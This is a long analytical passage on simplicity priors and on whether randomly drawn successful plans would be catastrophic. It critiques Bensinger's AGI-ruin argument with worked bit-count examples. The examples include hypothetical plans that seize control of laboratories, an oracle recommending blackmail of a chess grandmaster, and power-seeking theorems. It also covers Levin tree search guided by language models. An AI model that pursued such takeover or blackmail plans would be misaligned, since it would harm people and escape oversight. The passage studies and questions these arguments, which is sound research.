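Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring description length relative to everything the learner can already access, which they call its "information vantage point". Formally, they give a universal computer U a second input, q, which programs can read and whose contents don't count toward program length. For an AI with a command line, q might hold the contents of its storage devices and a snapshot of the internet.

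In the *Hamlet* example, the download command is 28 characters, or 224 bits at eight bits each. For a reader who knows the play, the phrase "Text of Hamlet" is enough, and it takes 14 characters, or 112 bits. The phrase therefore gives the text 2^112 times as much weight as the command does. Neither reader has chosen an unnatural language, but they have different information.

Let M^q(x) be the probability that U, running a random program with access to q, produces output that begins with x. A predictor's log loss is log2(1/probability), where the probability is the one it gave to the data that actually came up. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that, for any data x and any rival predictor with code p,

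loss of M^q − loss of the rival ≤ MI^q(p:x) + a constant.

Here MI^q(p:x) = log2(M^(p,q)(x)/M^q(x)), which is the number of bits of loss that access to p would save someone who already has q. The constant depends only on U. The proof has three steps:

1. A random program with access to p has a fixed chance of starting with an instruction to run the rival. The probability the rival gives to x is therefore at most a constant times M^p(x).
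2. Access to q as well can't reduce M^p(x) by more than a constant factor, because a program can ignore q. So the rival's probability is also at most a constant times M^(p,q)(x).
3. Dividing by M^q(x) and taking logarithms gives the bound.

A rival can therefore do much better only if its code contains information about the data that isn't in q. A hidden copy of the answers would let it win easily, but a million unrelated random bits wouldn't help. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a short program with access to q and random bits is very unlikely to create such information.

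The theorem gives a good reason to use M^q for prediction. If people have a more suitable computer than U, they can put an interpreter for it in q, and a program can then refer to that interpreter briefly. They still have to choose U. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest a computer that everyone could agree on, with short interpreters for the machines used in their proofs.

A prior over plans can change enormously depending on the information it assumes. If q contains a detailed recipe for a catastrophe, a short pointer to the recipe is enough to specify the plan. Without the recipe, specifying the same plan might take thousands of bits. Anyone who uses such a prior in an argument therefore has to state whose information it assumes.

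The theorem also covers only log loss, which lets a predictor hedge by giving intermediate probabilities. If the predictor instead has to commit to 0 or 1 and loses a point for each mistake, a sequence like Putnam's can make M^q wrong every time, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time. Choosing a plan is also a commitment, so the theorem doesn't show that plans drawn from M^q would be good.

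Information in q also affects predictions differently from information learned as data. A predictor that has seen a long run of zeros becomes nearly certain that the next bit is 0, and more so as the run gets longer. If the zeros are in q instead and prediction starts afresh, the next bit might have nothing to do with them, so the probability of a 1 stays above some fixed positive level however many zeros q contains.

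### How many bits a task takes with a pretrained model

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured description length from one such vantage point: access to a pretrained language model. They define a task's complexity at performance δ as

C(T_δ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T.

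In the conditional version, C(T_δ given θ), the program can use the model's weights θ, which don't count toward its length. The program runs in a Python interpreter, and Python's libraries don't count either. Its length includes its own code and any prompt, training examples or additional weights it contains.

The shortest useful programs contained prompts. Longer ones contained examples for training the model further, and the longest contained additional weights. The researchers encoded the prompts and examples using the model's own probabilities, so text to which the model assigns high probability takes up little space.

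Small programs greatly improved the pretrained models' scores. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the 32-billion-parameter model Olmo3-32B to 72.2%, and one of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. In translation from English to French, a 3,992-bit program raised the smaller Olmo3-7B's score from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a measure of similarity to reference translations.

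These lengths are short because they don't count much of what the program relies on, such as the weights of Olmo3-32B. At 16 bits per parameter, those weights take up about 500 billion bits, more than 100 million times the length of the 4,358-bit program. Supplying such a model could change the lengths of other descriptions just as drastically, including that of human values.

Reaching the best performance could take much longer programs, depending on how the model was trained. After pretraining alone, Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, and the smaller SmolLM3 needed about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to either model. But the post-training data included GSM8K training examples, which may explain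 part of this change.

All these figures are upper bounds, since a shorter program may exist that nobody has found. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that the same approach could help assess the risk of releasing a model's weights. If C(T_δ) − C(T_δ given θ) is small for a harmful task, access to the model doesn't make the shortest program for that task much shorter. But they can't yet measure this difference, because estimating C(T_δ) would require finding the shortest program that does the task without a pretrained model.

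## Testing the claim that most simple successful plans are dangerous

The argument about plans in "any extant formal language" comes from Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. Bensinger published it in April 2023 in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (AGI means artificial general intelligence).

Bensinger imagines picking a plan at random from everything that someone could write down in such a language, with the plan's length determining how likely it is to be picked. All we know about the plan is that carrying it out would achieve some technological goal far beyond human ability. The example is fast whole-brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the workings of a human brain at high speed. Bensinger concludes that pressing a button to execute the plan would very probably kill everyone, and gives three reasons:

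1. The task is so hard that succeeding usually requires a lot of new knowledge and technology, enough to do many other dangerous things.
2. A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers as many resources as possible and eliminates potential threats. Such steps help with almost any goal, a claim that goes by the name of instrumental convergence.
3. Human bodies are resources, and so are the food, water, air and sunlight that people need. People are also a potential threat, since they could build a rival AI.

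The first reason shows only that a successful plan would involve gaining dangerous capabilities. Most countries that have built nuclear power stations have never built a bomb, although building the stations takes much of the same knowledge. The conclusion that people would die rests on the other two reasons, which depend on how many resources the plan uses. If it uses as many as possible, nothing is left for people, but a plan might succeed with far fewer.

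### Danger in plans or in agents

Bensinger argues that the danger lies in any sequence of actions that pushes the world into a sufficiently hard-to-reach state, whoever or whatever wrote the sequence. He offers this as a correction to people who attribute AI's danger to something murky about "agents" or self-awareness.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* contains an earlier version of the claim, in a paraphrased conversation where the AI researcher John Wentworth explains the thinking of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most of the plans that might work would acquire resources, and most of those would do so in ways unfriendly to human values. This would be true before anyone chose or carried out a plan, so the problem would also affect an "oracle", an AI that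 only answers questions. Wentworth thinks good plans could be extremely rare, whereas many people imagine that if they asked an oracle for 100 plans, about half would be reasonable.

In the comments on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Bensinger explains that this matters in practice because people who think the danger is in a program may hope to contain it. If the danger is in the actions, people who carry out a plan they don't understand can cause the same disaster themselves, even if the program is contained.

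The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected strongly to this framing. In a reply that Bensinger copied into the comments, he wrote that agents that try to achieve goals are the core of the worry, so it is wrong to call this a misconception. Another commenter defended Bensinger, arguing that instrumental convergence is a property of problems, not of agents.

A list of plans has no typical member until someone specifies how to draw from it. Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, made a similar point in the same discussion. Any process that generates plans can be described as random sampling from some prior, so a conclusion about danger has to rest on a claim about that particular prior.

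### Three ways to require success

Bensinger specifies a prior, but "successfully achieve" could mean several things. Suppose there are only two plans for building the emulation. The safe one takes 1,000 bits to write and has a 30% chance of working. The dangerous one takes 1,020 bits and has a 90% chance. Under the prior alone, the safe plan is 2^20 (about a million) times as probable as the dangerous one.

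The most literal reading is a filter that discards every plan that would fail and draws from the rest. Each plan either works or doesn't, and the percentages describe our uncertainty about which. Assuming the two outcomes are independent, there is a 27% chance that both plans work, in which case the odds remain a million to one in favour of the safe one, and a 63% chance that only the dangerous plan works, in which case it is certain to be drawn. When at least one plan works, the filter therefore returns the dangerous plan about 68% of the time.

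Alternatively, we can weight each plan by its chance of success. A plan of L bits that works with probability p then has a weight of

2^-L × p = 2^-(L + log2(1/p)).

The odds in favour of the safe plan are (0.3 × 2^-1000)/(0.9 × 2^-1020), or about 350,000 to 1, so the dangerous plan has a probability of about 3 in a million. These odds apply if someone draws one plan, tries it, and tells us it worked. The filter gives such a different answer because it keeps drawing until it finds a plan that works. When only the dangerous plan works, a single draw almost always produces the safe plan and fails.

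The two rules agree if there are many plans of each kind and their outcomes are independent, since about 30% of the safe plans and 90% of the dangerous ones then pass the filter. They can disagree if plans fail together. For example, if every safe plan relies on a brain-scanning technique that turns out to be impossible, none of them passes, even if there are thousands. The result with the filter therefore depends heavily on whether any reasonably short safe plan works.

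On the third reading, the rule is to pick the plan most likely to succeed. This rule selects the dangerous plan, and would still select it if that plan were a billion bits long or only slightly more likely to work than the safe one. Length has no effect, so an argument that uses this rule doesn't involve a simplicity prior.

Wentworth's list, which ranks plans by how likely they are to work, suggests this third reading. A commenter defending Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* on the Effective Altruism Forum also suggests it, writing that sufficiently powerful optimisation behaves like maximisation for practical purposes.

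A chess example from the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* shows how much the choice matters. An oracle is asked for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster. Good moves would almost certainly be enough, but the person following the oracle's advice might have a heart attack or become arrogant and spoil the plan. The oracle therefore recommends first asking about the grandmaster's recent trip to Madrid, which is a veiled threat to reveal an affair. If good moves alone win 99% of the time and adding blackmail raises this to 99.9%, choosing the plan most likely to succeed means choosing blackmail. Under the weighting rule, the higher chance of success is worth log2(0.999/0.99), or about 0.013 bits. Describing the blackmail would almost certainly take more bits than that, so the rule would favor good moves alone.

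### How many bits safety takes

The two-plan example assumed that the dangerous plan was longer. Wentworth gives a reason to expect it to be shorter. The instruction "pursue this goal by whatever means work" takes few bits to specify, while human values are complex and take many. If so, a plan that protects people needs extra text.

If the lengths are swapped, so that the dangerous plan takes 1,000 bits and the safe one 1,020, and the chances of success stay the same, the weighting rule favours the dangerous plan by about 3 million to 1. The filter also favours it, by a million to 1, if both plans work. Picking the plan most likely to succeed still selects the dangerous one.

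If someone asks an oracle for 100 plans, the chance that any of them is dangerous is about 1 in 3,500 with the original lengths. After the swap, the chance that any of them is safe is about 1 in 30,000, so reading the plans carefully wouldn't help.

Length matters so much because differences in the chance of success usually have little effect on a plan's weight. A threefold difference in the chance of success has the same effect as a length difference of log2(3), or about 1.6 bits. The safe plan's chance of success would have to fall to about 1 in 1.2 million to offset a 20-bit advantage in length. Bensinger's second reason, that gathering resources makes success more likely, therefore has a large effect under the weighting rule only if plans that gather fewer resources almost never work.

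The claim may be true for some tasks. In a comment on the Wentworth dialogue, Ngo asked which ones, replacing "cure cancer" with other goals, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. Ngo thought the argument clearly failed for chess, probably failed for solving the Riemann hypothesis, and might work for the galaxy, although its structure was the same each time. One commenter suggested in reply that danger depends on how hard a task is and how much it involves the outside world, which would make mathematics safe. This criterion doesn't settle whether brain emulation is safe.

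The claim that safety takes extra bits also depends on what happens by default. In the same comments, someone pointed out that killing everyone should be easy, since people can survive only within a limited range of temperatures, pressures and atmospheres. Suppose a plan resets the atmosphere, and only one in 2^50 possible settings is survivable. A safe version of that plan needs about 50 extra bits to specify a survivable setting. But a plan that never touches the atmosphere needs no extra bits to keep it survivable.

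In a conversation quoted in Bensinger's post, Yudkowsky offers a related intuition that the less we trust our arguments about the future, the more we should expect the solar system to end up in a random configuration, and almost no such configuration contains people. He says this isn't a fully valid argument. It also uses a prior over outcomes, which can differ greatly from a prior over plans. For example, a plan that ends with a laboratory switching on an emulation leaves most of the solar system as it was, and its author doesn't have to specify the position of every planet.

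A plan could be safe because it contains a description of what people value, or because it does little outside the laboratory. Wentworth's argument about complexity applies only to the first kind, since the second needs no such description. But the second kind might be too weak for the task.

A critic in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion argued that a hunter-gatherer might have thought modern airlines would require enslaving much of society. In reply, a defender of the post agreed that people could build brain emulations safely in many ways, but attributed this to their human values. Both sides therefore accept that safe plans exist, but disagree about how much of the total weight such plans have.

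### Why counting variants doesn't settle it

One could also defend Bensinger's conclusion by counting variants of plans. If a plan seizes control of everything, many of its later details may not matter, so a huge number of slightly different versions would all work. Together, these versions might outweigh the safe plans.

Under a simplicity prior, however, the number of versions of a plan doesn't affect their total weight, just as the number of free choices didn't in Bäckström and Jonsson's counter problem. If a plan has r bits that must be right and m free bits that can take any value, it has 2^m versions, each with weight 2^-(r + m), so their total weight is 2^-r.

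Adding 500 free bits to the dangerous plan in the original example gives it 2^500 versions but leaves its total weight at 2^-1020.

*Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* applies this to programs padded with "dead code", which never runs. If marking off 1,000 bits of dead code takes G extra bits, all the padded versions of a program together add only 2^-G times the original's weight.

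Counting versions does matter if every program of total length N is equally probable. A program with r required bits then has about 2^(N − r) versions out of 2^N, so its share is again 2^-r. The preference for simplicity can come from the weights or from the number of versions, but using both would count it twice.

The important quantity is therefore the number of bits that must be right. If a fraction f of the settings for some step would work, that step adds log2(1/f) bits to the total, so the total doesn't have to correspond to a whole number of instructions. A dial with 1,024 settings adds ten bits if only one setting works, but two bits if 256 do.

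This gives Bensinger's side a better version of the argument. Suppose a safe plan for brain emulation has 1,000 bits that must be right. A plan that first seizes control of the world's laboratories and computers allows for many more failed experiments, so perhaps 300 of those bits no longer have to be right. It needs only 700 bits for the research, plus the bits needed to seize control.

If seizing control takes 200 bits, the dangerous plan needs 900 bits in total and has 2^100 times the weight of the safe one. If it takes 400, the dangerous plan needs 1,100 and the safe plan has 2^100 times its weight. A takeover would have to deal with governments, armies and rival AI systems, and early mistakes could make it fail. Safe plans can also replace some instructions with trial and error, so the advantage of seizing control is only the bits it saves beyond those that trial and error saves.

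The takeover's chance of success also matters. One commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion argued that an AI's plans should be feasible and efficient, so they won't include overpowering humanity if the AI expects this to fail or be inefficient. Under the weighting rule, a 1% chance of success counts against a plan as much as 6.6 extra bits of length. That is a small penalty if taking control shortens the rest of the plan by 100 bits, but it could decide a close comparison. The objection is stronger if the AI picks the plan most likely to succeed, since a plan with a 1% chance would usually lose to a more reliable one.

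### The objection in the comments and the replies

A comment on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* makes the central objection. The commenter doesn't see why lethal plans should dominate a simplicity-weighted distribution conditioned only on success. The commenter guesses that Bensinger is counting variants, and answers that a complete plan for taking over the world might easily be complex enough to cancel the advantage of having more variants.

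The commenter then considers weighting plans by their probability of success. This would favour plans to take over everything, but simpler, harmless plans might still be likely enough to succeed that they outweigh them. The commenter suspects that Bensinger is assuming the AI will maximise the probability of success, and asks why it would.

An AI might instead search through plans and stop at the first one that seems good enough. In the original two-plan example, an AI that checks shorter plans first and accepts any plan with at least a 25% chance of success would choose the safe one. If it required a 50% chance, it would reject the safe plan and choose the dangerous one. If the dangerous plan were the shorter one, the AI would choose it at either threshold. The commenter concludes that the outcome depends on the AI's own search biases, which are an empirical question.

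This comment seems to have received no direct reply. The closest thing to an answer is the claim that powerful optimisation behaves like maximisation. If true, this claim would support the third reading, but it would also make the weighting by length irrelevant. It doesn't show that conditioning on success is enough.

Another commenter agreed that most random successful plans would be dangerous, but for a different reason. They thought such plans would mostly amount to "run this program on your computers, then do what it says", where the program creates an extremely capable AI. They therefore found the argument mostly circular, and thought the strange space of short programs was a poor guide to how AI would behave in practice. They also expected the AI to take over the world, but not necessarily to kill everyone.

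A simplicity prior strongly favours plans that create a capable planner and follow its advice. Suppose that full instructions for building a brain emulation take 10 million bits, while a program that creates such a planner and follows its advice takes 100,000 bits. The program then has 2^9,900,000 times the weight of the full instructions. Bäckström and Jonsson's "search until something works" is also short, so it has the same advantage.

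Bensinger replied that this makes the argument longer but not circular. If a typical short plan kills everyone by building an AI, it still kills everyone. Whether it does so through one AI or a chain of them isn't Bensinger's main point.

That answers the charge of circularity, but it weakens the claim that the danger lies in plans and not in agents. If nearly all the weight is on plans that create a planner, the danger depends on what that planner tries to do. A program that creates an AI that cares about people may or may not be longer than one that creates an AI with some other goal. Facts about the resources needed for brain emulation can't settle this, so Ngo's worry about agents applies again.

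### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Several theorems seem to support instrumental convergence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists ones by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Turner and colleagues, Turner and Tadepalli, and Krakovna and Kramar. If such a theorem showed that successful plans usually seize power, it would provide the premise that Bensinger's argument lacks.

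A small example shows the idea behind the 2021 results by Alexander Turner and colleagues. An agent can go left, to a single final state, or right, to a junction from which it can reach any of three others. There are 24 ways to distribute four different rewards among the four final states. In 18 of them, the highest reward is on the right, so an agent that takes the best route goes right for 75% of the possible reward functions. With a million final states on the right, the figure would be almost 100%. Going right is usually best because it leaves more options open, which is roughly what "power" means in these theorems.

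The general results concern Markov decision processes, models made up of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. They cover environments in which one set of options includes a copy of another. Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with the versions of it made by moving its rewards between states, and they assume that the agent acts optimally. The later theorem by Turner and Tadepalli also covers some agents that don't.

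These theorems are about which plans are good as the goal varies. Bensinger keeps the goal fixed and varies the plan, which can give a different answer. Suppose that all four final states contain a working brain emulation, so every route succeeds. A code uses one bit to choose left or right, and routes on the right need another log2(3) bits to specify the final state. Each of the three routes on the right has a weight of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, so together they weigh 1/2, the same as the single route on the left.

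If there are a million final states on the right, choosing one takes about 20 more bits, which makes each plan that goes right about a million times less likely. There are also a million times as many such plans, so the total probability of going right is still 1/2. The best route for a random reward function almost always goes right, but a random successful plan does so only half the time.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual arguments about AI and power need a strong version of instrumental convergence, which neither the theorem by Turner and colleagues nor similar results establish. Power may be useful for most goals even if AI systems would not pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity.

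*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* is more favorable to the idea of convergence, but also says that the theorems make substantial assumptions about the situations agents face. It concludes that convergence is more likely to predict what AI systems do if they have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent with a small chance of slightly more influence has much less reason to give up other things for it.

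Bensinger's May 2023 follow-up, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, also requires more than ordinary instrumental convergence. It requires "catastrophic" convergence, meaning that a wide variety of goals imply strategies that kill everyone if the opportunity arises. Bensinger argues that most goals would favour killing everyone if there were a sufficiently easy and reliable way to do it. This is a conditional claim about agents with goals. To turn it into a claim about random plans, one would also have to show that such methods exist and that plans using them have most of the weight.

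### The premises the argument needs

Let D be the total weight of the dangerous plans that work, and S the total weight of the safe plans that work. The probability that a random successful plan is dangerous is D/(D + S). For this to be at least 99%, D has to be at least 99 times S. That is an advantage of log2(99), or about 6.6 bits, which is less than the eight bits we counted for a single character of Python.

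Since the true difference could be hundreds or thousands of bits, the probability may well be extremely close to 0% or 100%. But if we are equally unsure which side has the advantage, we should put the chance of drawing a dangerous plan at around 50%. To reach Bensinger's "very high probability", someone has to defend all of the following premises:

1. **The code.** There is a specific language, with a specific set of background information, in which it makes sense to measure plans.
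2. **The rule for success.** The argument filters plans or weights them by their chance of success. If it picks the likeliest plan instead, it needs evidence that an AI would search that way, and the simplicity prior does no work.
3. **The cost of control.** Seizing power removes more bits from the rest of the plan than it adds, even after subtracting log2(1/p) for the chance p that the takeover works.
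4. **The cost of restraint.** Plans that avoid harm by doing little outside the laboratory are too unlikely to work, or need too many bits, to make up for this.
5. **The outcome for people.** Plans that seize control usually go on to kill everyone. An AI that took over and left people alive would be a disaster, but it wouldn't fit Bensinger's conclusion.

Neither Bensinger's three reasons nor the power-seeking theorems provide an estimate of the number of bits in the third and fourth premises. Even if all five premises were true, the conclusion would apply only to plans drawn in this way, so Bensinger also needs the claim that machine learning produces something similar.

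## Replacing plan length with the prior of a world model and an action model

Trained AI systems propose actions that training has made probable, and some also predict what would follow from those actions. They don't draw their plans from a list weighted by length. A commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, by Bensinger of MIRI, argued that this makes a large difference. The commenter agreed that Bensinger had used an explicit simplicity prior on plan length, but thought the implicit prior on "the world and action models which generate plans" was more relevant for judging whether an AI thinks like a person.

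### Effective length

An explicit prior over plan length gives a plan x of L(x) bits a weight of 2^-L(x). To write the implicit prior in similar terms, let m be an action model that training might produce, w(m) the probability that training produces it, and π_m(x) the probability that m then proposes x. The plan's probability is the average

P(x) = Σ(m) w(m) × π_m(x),

and its effective length is log2(1/P(x)) bits.

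For an ideal Bayesian learner with a simplicity prior, w(m) would be proportional to 2^-K(m) times the probability that m assigns to the training data. This prior favours simple models, and a simple model can propose long plans. Real training matches this ideal only roughly, and only experiments can show how strongly neural networks favour simple functions.

Since every probability distribution has a matching prefix-free code, the implicit prior also measures description length. Training fits the description language to the data, so the person making an argument about AI no longer chooses it. But people still influence the language when they choose the training data and the network's design. They also influence it when they write the prompt, because an action model's probabilities depend on what came before the plan.

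The average is never smaller than any one of its terms, so for every model m

effective length of x ≤ log2(1/w(m)) + log2(1/π_m(x)).

The right-hand side is the number of bits needed to pick out the model, plus the number needed to specify the plan using that model. A model that training rarely produces can therefore account for most of a plan's probability. Suppose 90% of training runs produce a model under which some plan takes 40 bits to specify, and 10% produce one under which it takes 20. Nearly all of the plan's probability then comes from the rarer model, and the plan's effective length is 23.3 bits, with 3.3 bits to pick out that model and 20 to specify the plan.

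A developer who trains a single system gets one model rather than this average, and under that model the plan takes either 40 bits or 20. The plan is about a million times more probable in the 20-bit case. The mixture is right for forecasting what training will produce, but once training is over, the developer needs to know π_m for the resulting model.

### What the world model adds

An action model alone gives high probability to familiar plans, including ones that fail. A world model can correct for this by predicting which plans will work. If the system weights each plan by its predicted chance of success s, it follows the weighting rule from Bensinger's argument, but with a learned prior instead of one based on plan length. This adds log2(1/s) bits to each plan's effective length, up to a constant shared by all plans.

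Suppose a familiar plan takes 13 bits to encode under the action model and has a predicted 1 in 16 chance of success, while an unusual plan takes 20 bits and is almost certain to work. The 1 in 16 chance adds 4 bits, so the totals are 17 and about 20, and the familiar plan is about 8 times as probable. If the world model instead predicts a 1 in 1,024 chance for the familiar plan, its total rises to 23 and the unusual plan becomes about 8 times as probable. This reversal happens whether the lower prediction is correct or a mistake in the world model.

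Researchers can also build a preference for simplicity into the world model. *Simplifying Latent Dynamics with Softly State-Invariant World Models* describes a world model that compresses what the agent observes into an internal state. Its training penalises the mutual information between that state and the change an action produces in it, which makes each action's effect easier to predict. This favours regular worlds, as AIXI does, and doesn't limit how many actions a plan can contain.

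### A long familiar plan and a short strange one

Suppose a system can take any of ten actions at each step. Under a prior over action lists, each action adds log2(10), or 3.32 bits, to a plan's description. Ignoring the few bits needed to encode where the plan stops, an 8-step plan takes 26.6 bits and a 40-step plan takes 132.9, so the short plan is 10^32 times as probable.

Now let a trained action model set the probabilities. The 40-step plan might be a standard laboratory protocol in which each step usually follows the one before, and the model gives each step a probability of 80%. The 8-step plan is a series of moves that hardly anyone would make, with a probability of 1% each. The costs are now

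40 × log2(1/0.8) = 12.9 bits for the long plan,

8 × log2(1/0.01) = 53.2 bits for the short plan.

The long plan has become about 1.3 trillion times as probable as the short one.

With ten possible actions, a step that the model gives more than a 10% chance adds fewer bits than it did under the count of actions, and a less likely step adds more. The short plan would match the long one if each of its steps had a probability of about 33%. A single strange step can also add more bits than dozens of ordinary ones. If one of the 40 steps had a probability of one in a million, it would account for 20 of the plan's 32.5 bits.

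People don't simply choose plans with the fewest actions. *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation* (2023) uses puzzles in which a player writes a program to walk around a grid and switch on every light. The program can define a sequence of actions once and reuse it. Sanborn and colleagues had earlier used these puzzles to show that people prefer programs that are short or could be compressed into short ones. People may therefore prefer a long walk with a repeating pattern to a shorter irregular one. A model trained to predict such programs would have to learn this preference, even without an explicit rule about length in its training.

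### Searching in order of a learned prior

At 12.9 bits, the 40-step plan would turn up only about once in every 7,500 samples from the action model. Levin tree search, the algorithm that Orseau and colleagues developed from Levin's idea, uses the model's probabilities more systematically. Each node in its search tree is a sequence of actions from the start. To expand a node, the algorithm checks whether the sequence reaches the goal and, if it doesn't, adds every sequence that is one action longer to the list of candidates. The algorithm always expands the candidate with the lowest cost, where

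cost = d/π,

d is the number of actions in the sequence and π is the probability that the action model gives to it.

A search that always expands the most probable candidate first can fail to reach the goal. Suppose the first move is left or right, with probability 1/2 each, and that after a left move the model is certain of every later step. Every sequence on the left then has probability 1/2, however long it gets, so the search would never reach a goal two steps along on the right with probability 1/4. Levin tree search instead expands the sequence with the lowest ratio of length to probability. This ratio is 2/(1/4) = 8 for the goal and 2d for a left-hand sequence of d steps, so the search reaches the goal before it has gone more than four steps to the left.

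The algorithm comes with a guarantee. If any solution has cost c, the search finds a solution within c expansions, not counting the starting point. The proof is short:

1. A sequence always costs more than the shorter sequences it extends, because adding an action raises d and can't raise π. The search therefore expands sequences in order of cost, and everything it expands before finding a solution costs at most c.
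2. Consider the sequences where the branches of the searched tree end. Each has d/π ≤ c, so its length d is at most c × π.
3. Every node in the tree lies on the way to one of these endpoints, and an endpoint of length d has only d nodes on its path. The number of nodes is therefore at most the sum of the endpoints' lengths, which is at most c times the sum of their probabilities.
4. No endpoint extends another, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, just as those of codewords do in the Kraft inequality. The total is at most c.

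For the 40-step plan, c is 40/0.8^40, or about 300,000 expansions, which a computer could do quickly. For the 8-step plan, it is 8/0.01^8, or 8 × 10^16. A search guided by the number of actions would instead find the 8-step plan more easily. It would reach that plan after at most about 111 million sequences, while there are 10^40 sequences of 40 steps.

In bits, the cost is the plan's effective length plus log2(d), so it has the same form as Levin's Kt. The number of actions still counts, but only through its logarithm. Going from 8 actions to 40 at the same total probability adds 2.3 bits.

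*Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) tightened the guarantee. The original proof counts a node once for every branch that passes through it. The newer version replaces d/π with the sum of 1/π over the sequence and all the shorter sequences it extends, which lowers the limit for the 40-step plan to about 37,600.

They also showed how much faster a search can be if it can detect partial progress. If it could detect with certainty when it had completed the first 20 steps, it could search for each half separately, with a limit of about 430 expansions per half. Their algorithm divides its effort among searches that start from every node in the tree, giving more to promising nodes. In the best case, dividing a task into q parts reduces a search time of T to roughly q times the q-th root of T. A low probability for a whole plan is therefore weak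 protection if the plan splits into stages that a system can detect.

The experiments in the original paper used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The action model was a neural network trained by trial and error, and it solved about 65% of levels when it sampled one sequence of moves. With equal probabilities for all four moves and a limit of 100,000 expansions per level, Levin tree search solved 88 of 1,000 levels. With the network's probabilities, it solved all of them, using about 6.6 million expansions in total. The solutions averaged 39.8 moves. At 2 bits a move, a prior over action lists would assign about 80 bits to a typical solution, and no search could work through 2^80 possibilities.

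### Plans the action model almost rules out

A search guided by an action model may never reach a plan that the model gives almost no probability. Orseau and colleagues suggest mixing the model with a policy that gives every action an equal chance. If each gets half the weight, every plan's description length is at most one bit more than it is under whichever of the two gives it the higher probability.

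In the example with ten actions, the 40-step plan would then take 13.9 bits to encode and the 8-step plan 27.6, down from 53.2. The 8-step plan gets nearly all of its probability from the equal-chance policy, so the old prior over action lists is back at half weight, along with the strange short plans that the action model had almost excluded.

Mixing at every step has a similar effect. One version of the Sokoban experiment added 1% of noise to the network's probabilities, so every move had a probability of at least 1/400, which corresponds to at most log2(400), or 8.6 bits. This cut total expansions to about 5 million, mainly by helping on levels where the network had given a necessary move too little probability. Anyone relying on a model's prior to keep it away from dangerous plans would want to know about any such noise.

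The implicit prior also depends on whether a system searches for plans or samples them. Levin tree search is good at finding a single relatively probable plan. Repeated sampling works well when the plans that solve the problem have a high combined probability, even if each one is improbable. Suppose that every step is a choice between two equally likely actions, and that half of all 20-step sequences solve the problem. Sampling 20-step sequences takes two attempts on average, while Levin tree search first works through about a million shorter sequences. The two methods can produce different plans from the same action model, so anyone arguing about the implicit prior has to specify how the system turns probabilities into a plan.

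### Using a language model as the action model

In *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, Pendurkar and Sharon (2026) used language models to guide Levin tree search. Each step in the tree is a "thought", a coherent piece of text such as one move in a puzzle. A thought's probability is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens (small chunks of text).

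A model can write too many different thoughts to list, so at each expansion the researchers sampled up to three and removed duplicates. This weakens the guarantee, because the tree leaves out any good next step that wasn't sampled. The guarantee also covers only how soon the search finds a finished answer, and the experiments stopped at the first one whether or not it was right.

In Blocksworld, the model had to rearrange stacks of blocks in problems that required 2 to 12 moves. In PrOntoQA, it had to produce logical proofs of three to five steps, and in the third task it had to sort five numbers by swapping pairs. The researchers compared Levin tree search with guided depth-first search, which follows the branch that looks best all the way down before it tries another. If the first choice is split 51% to 49% between two branches, depth-first search can use up its whole search budget on the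 51% branch.

Budgets were small, and Pendurkar and Sharon measured them in thoughts generated. On Blocksworld and PrOntoQA, each thought counted twice for depth-first search, because it also needed the language model to judge the thought. On two-move Blocksworld problems, accuracy stopped improving at a budget of about 15. For the main comparison, the researchers made the budget for each task and model large enough for depth-first search to finish every problem. Llama 3.1 8B, the largest of the four models, gave these accuracies:

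| Task | Levin tree search | Guided depth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 2 moves | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| Blocksworld, 4 moves | 28.6% | 19.0% |
| Blocksworld, 6 moves | 17.8% | 9.2% |
| Blocksworld, 8 moves | 10.6% | 4.6% |
| Blocksworld, 10 moves | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| Blocksworld, 12 moves | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Sorting | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| PrOntoQA | 70.4% | 49.0% |

The other models did worse on most tasks. With Levin tree search, Llama 3.2 3B solved 15.5% of the two-move Blocksworld problems and none of those with 10 or 12 moves. All four models were small (1 to 8 billion parameters), so these accuracies are weak evidence of what the best systems of 2026 can do. The results show that a language model's own probabilities can guide a search without a separate method for evaluating each step.

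Accuracy falls as plans get longer, but the method doesn't penalise length as heavily as a count of actions would. Between 2 and 12 moves, each additional move reduced accuracy by about 15% on average, or about 0.24 bits. An explicit prior with only four possible actions would penalise each move by 2 bits. As with the million-move Tower of Hanoi, much of the loss in accuracy comes from mistakes at single steps, so it should shrink as models become more reliable.

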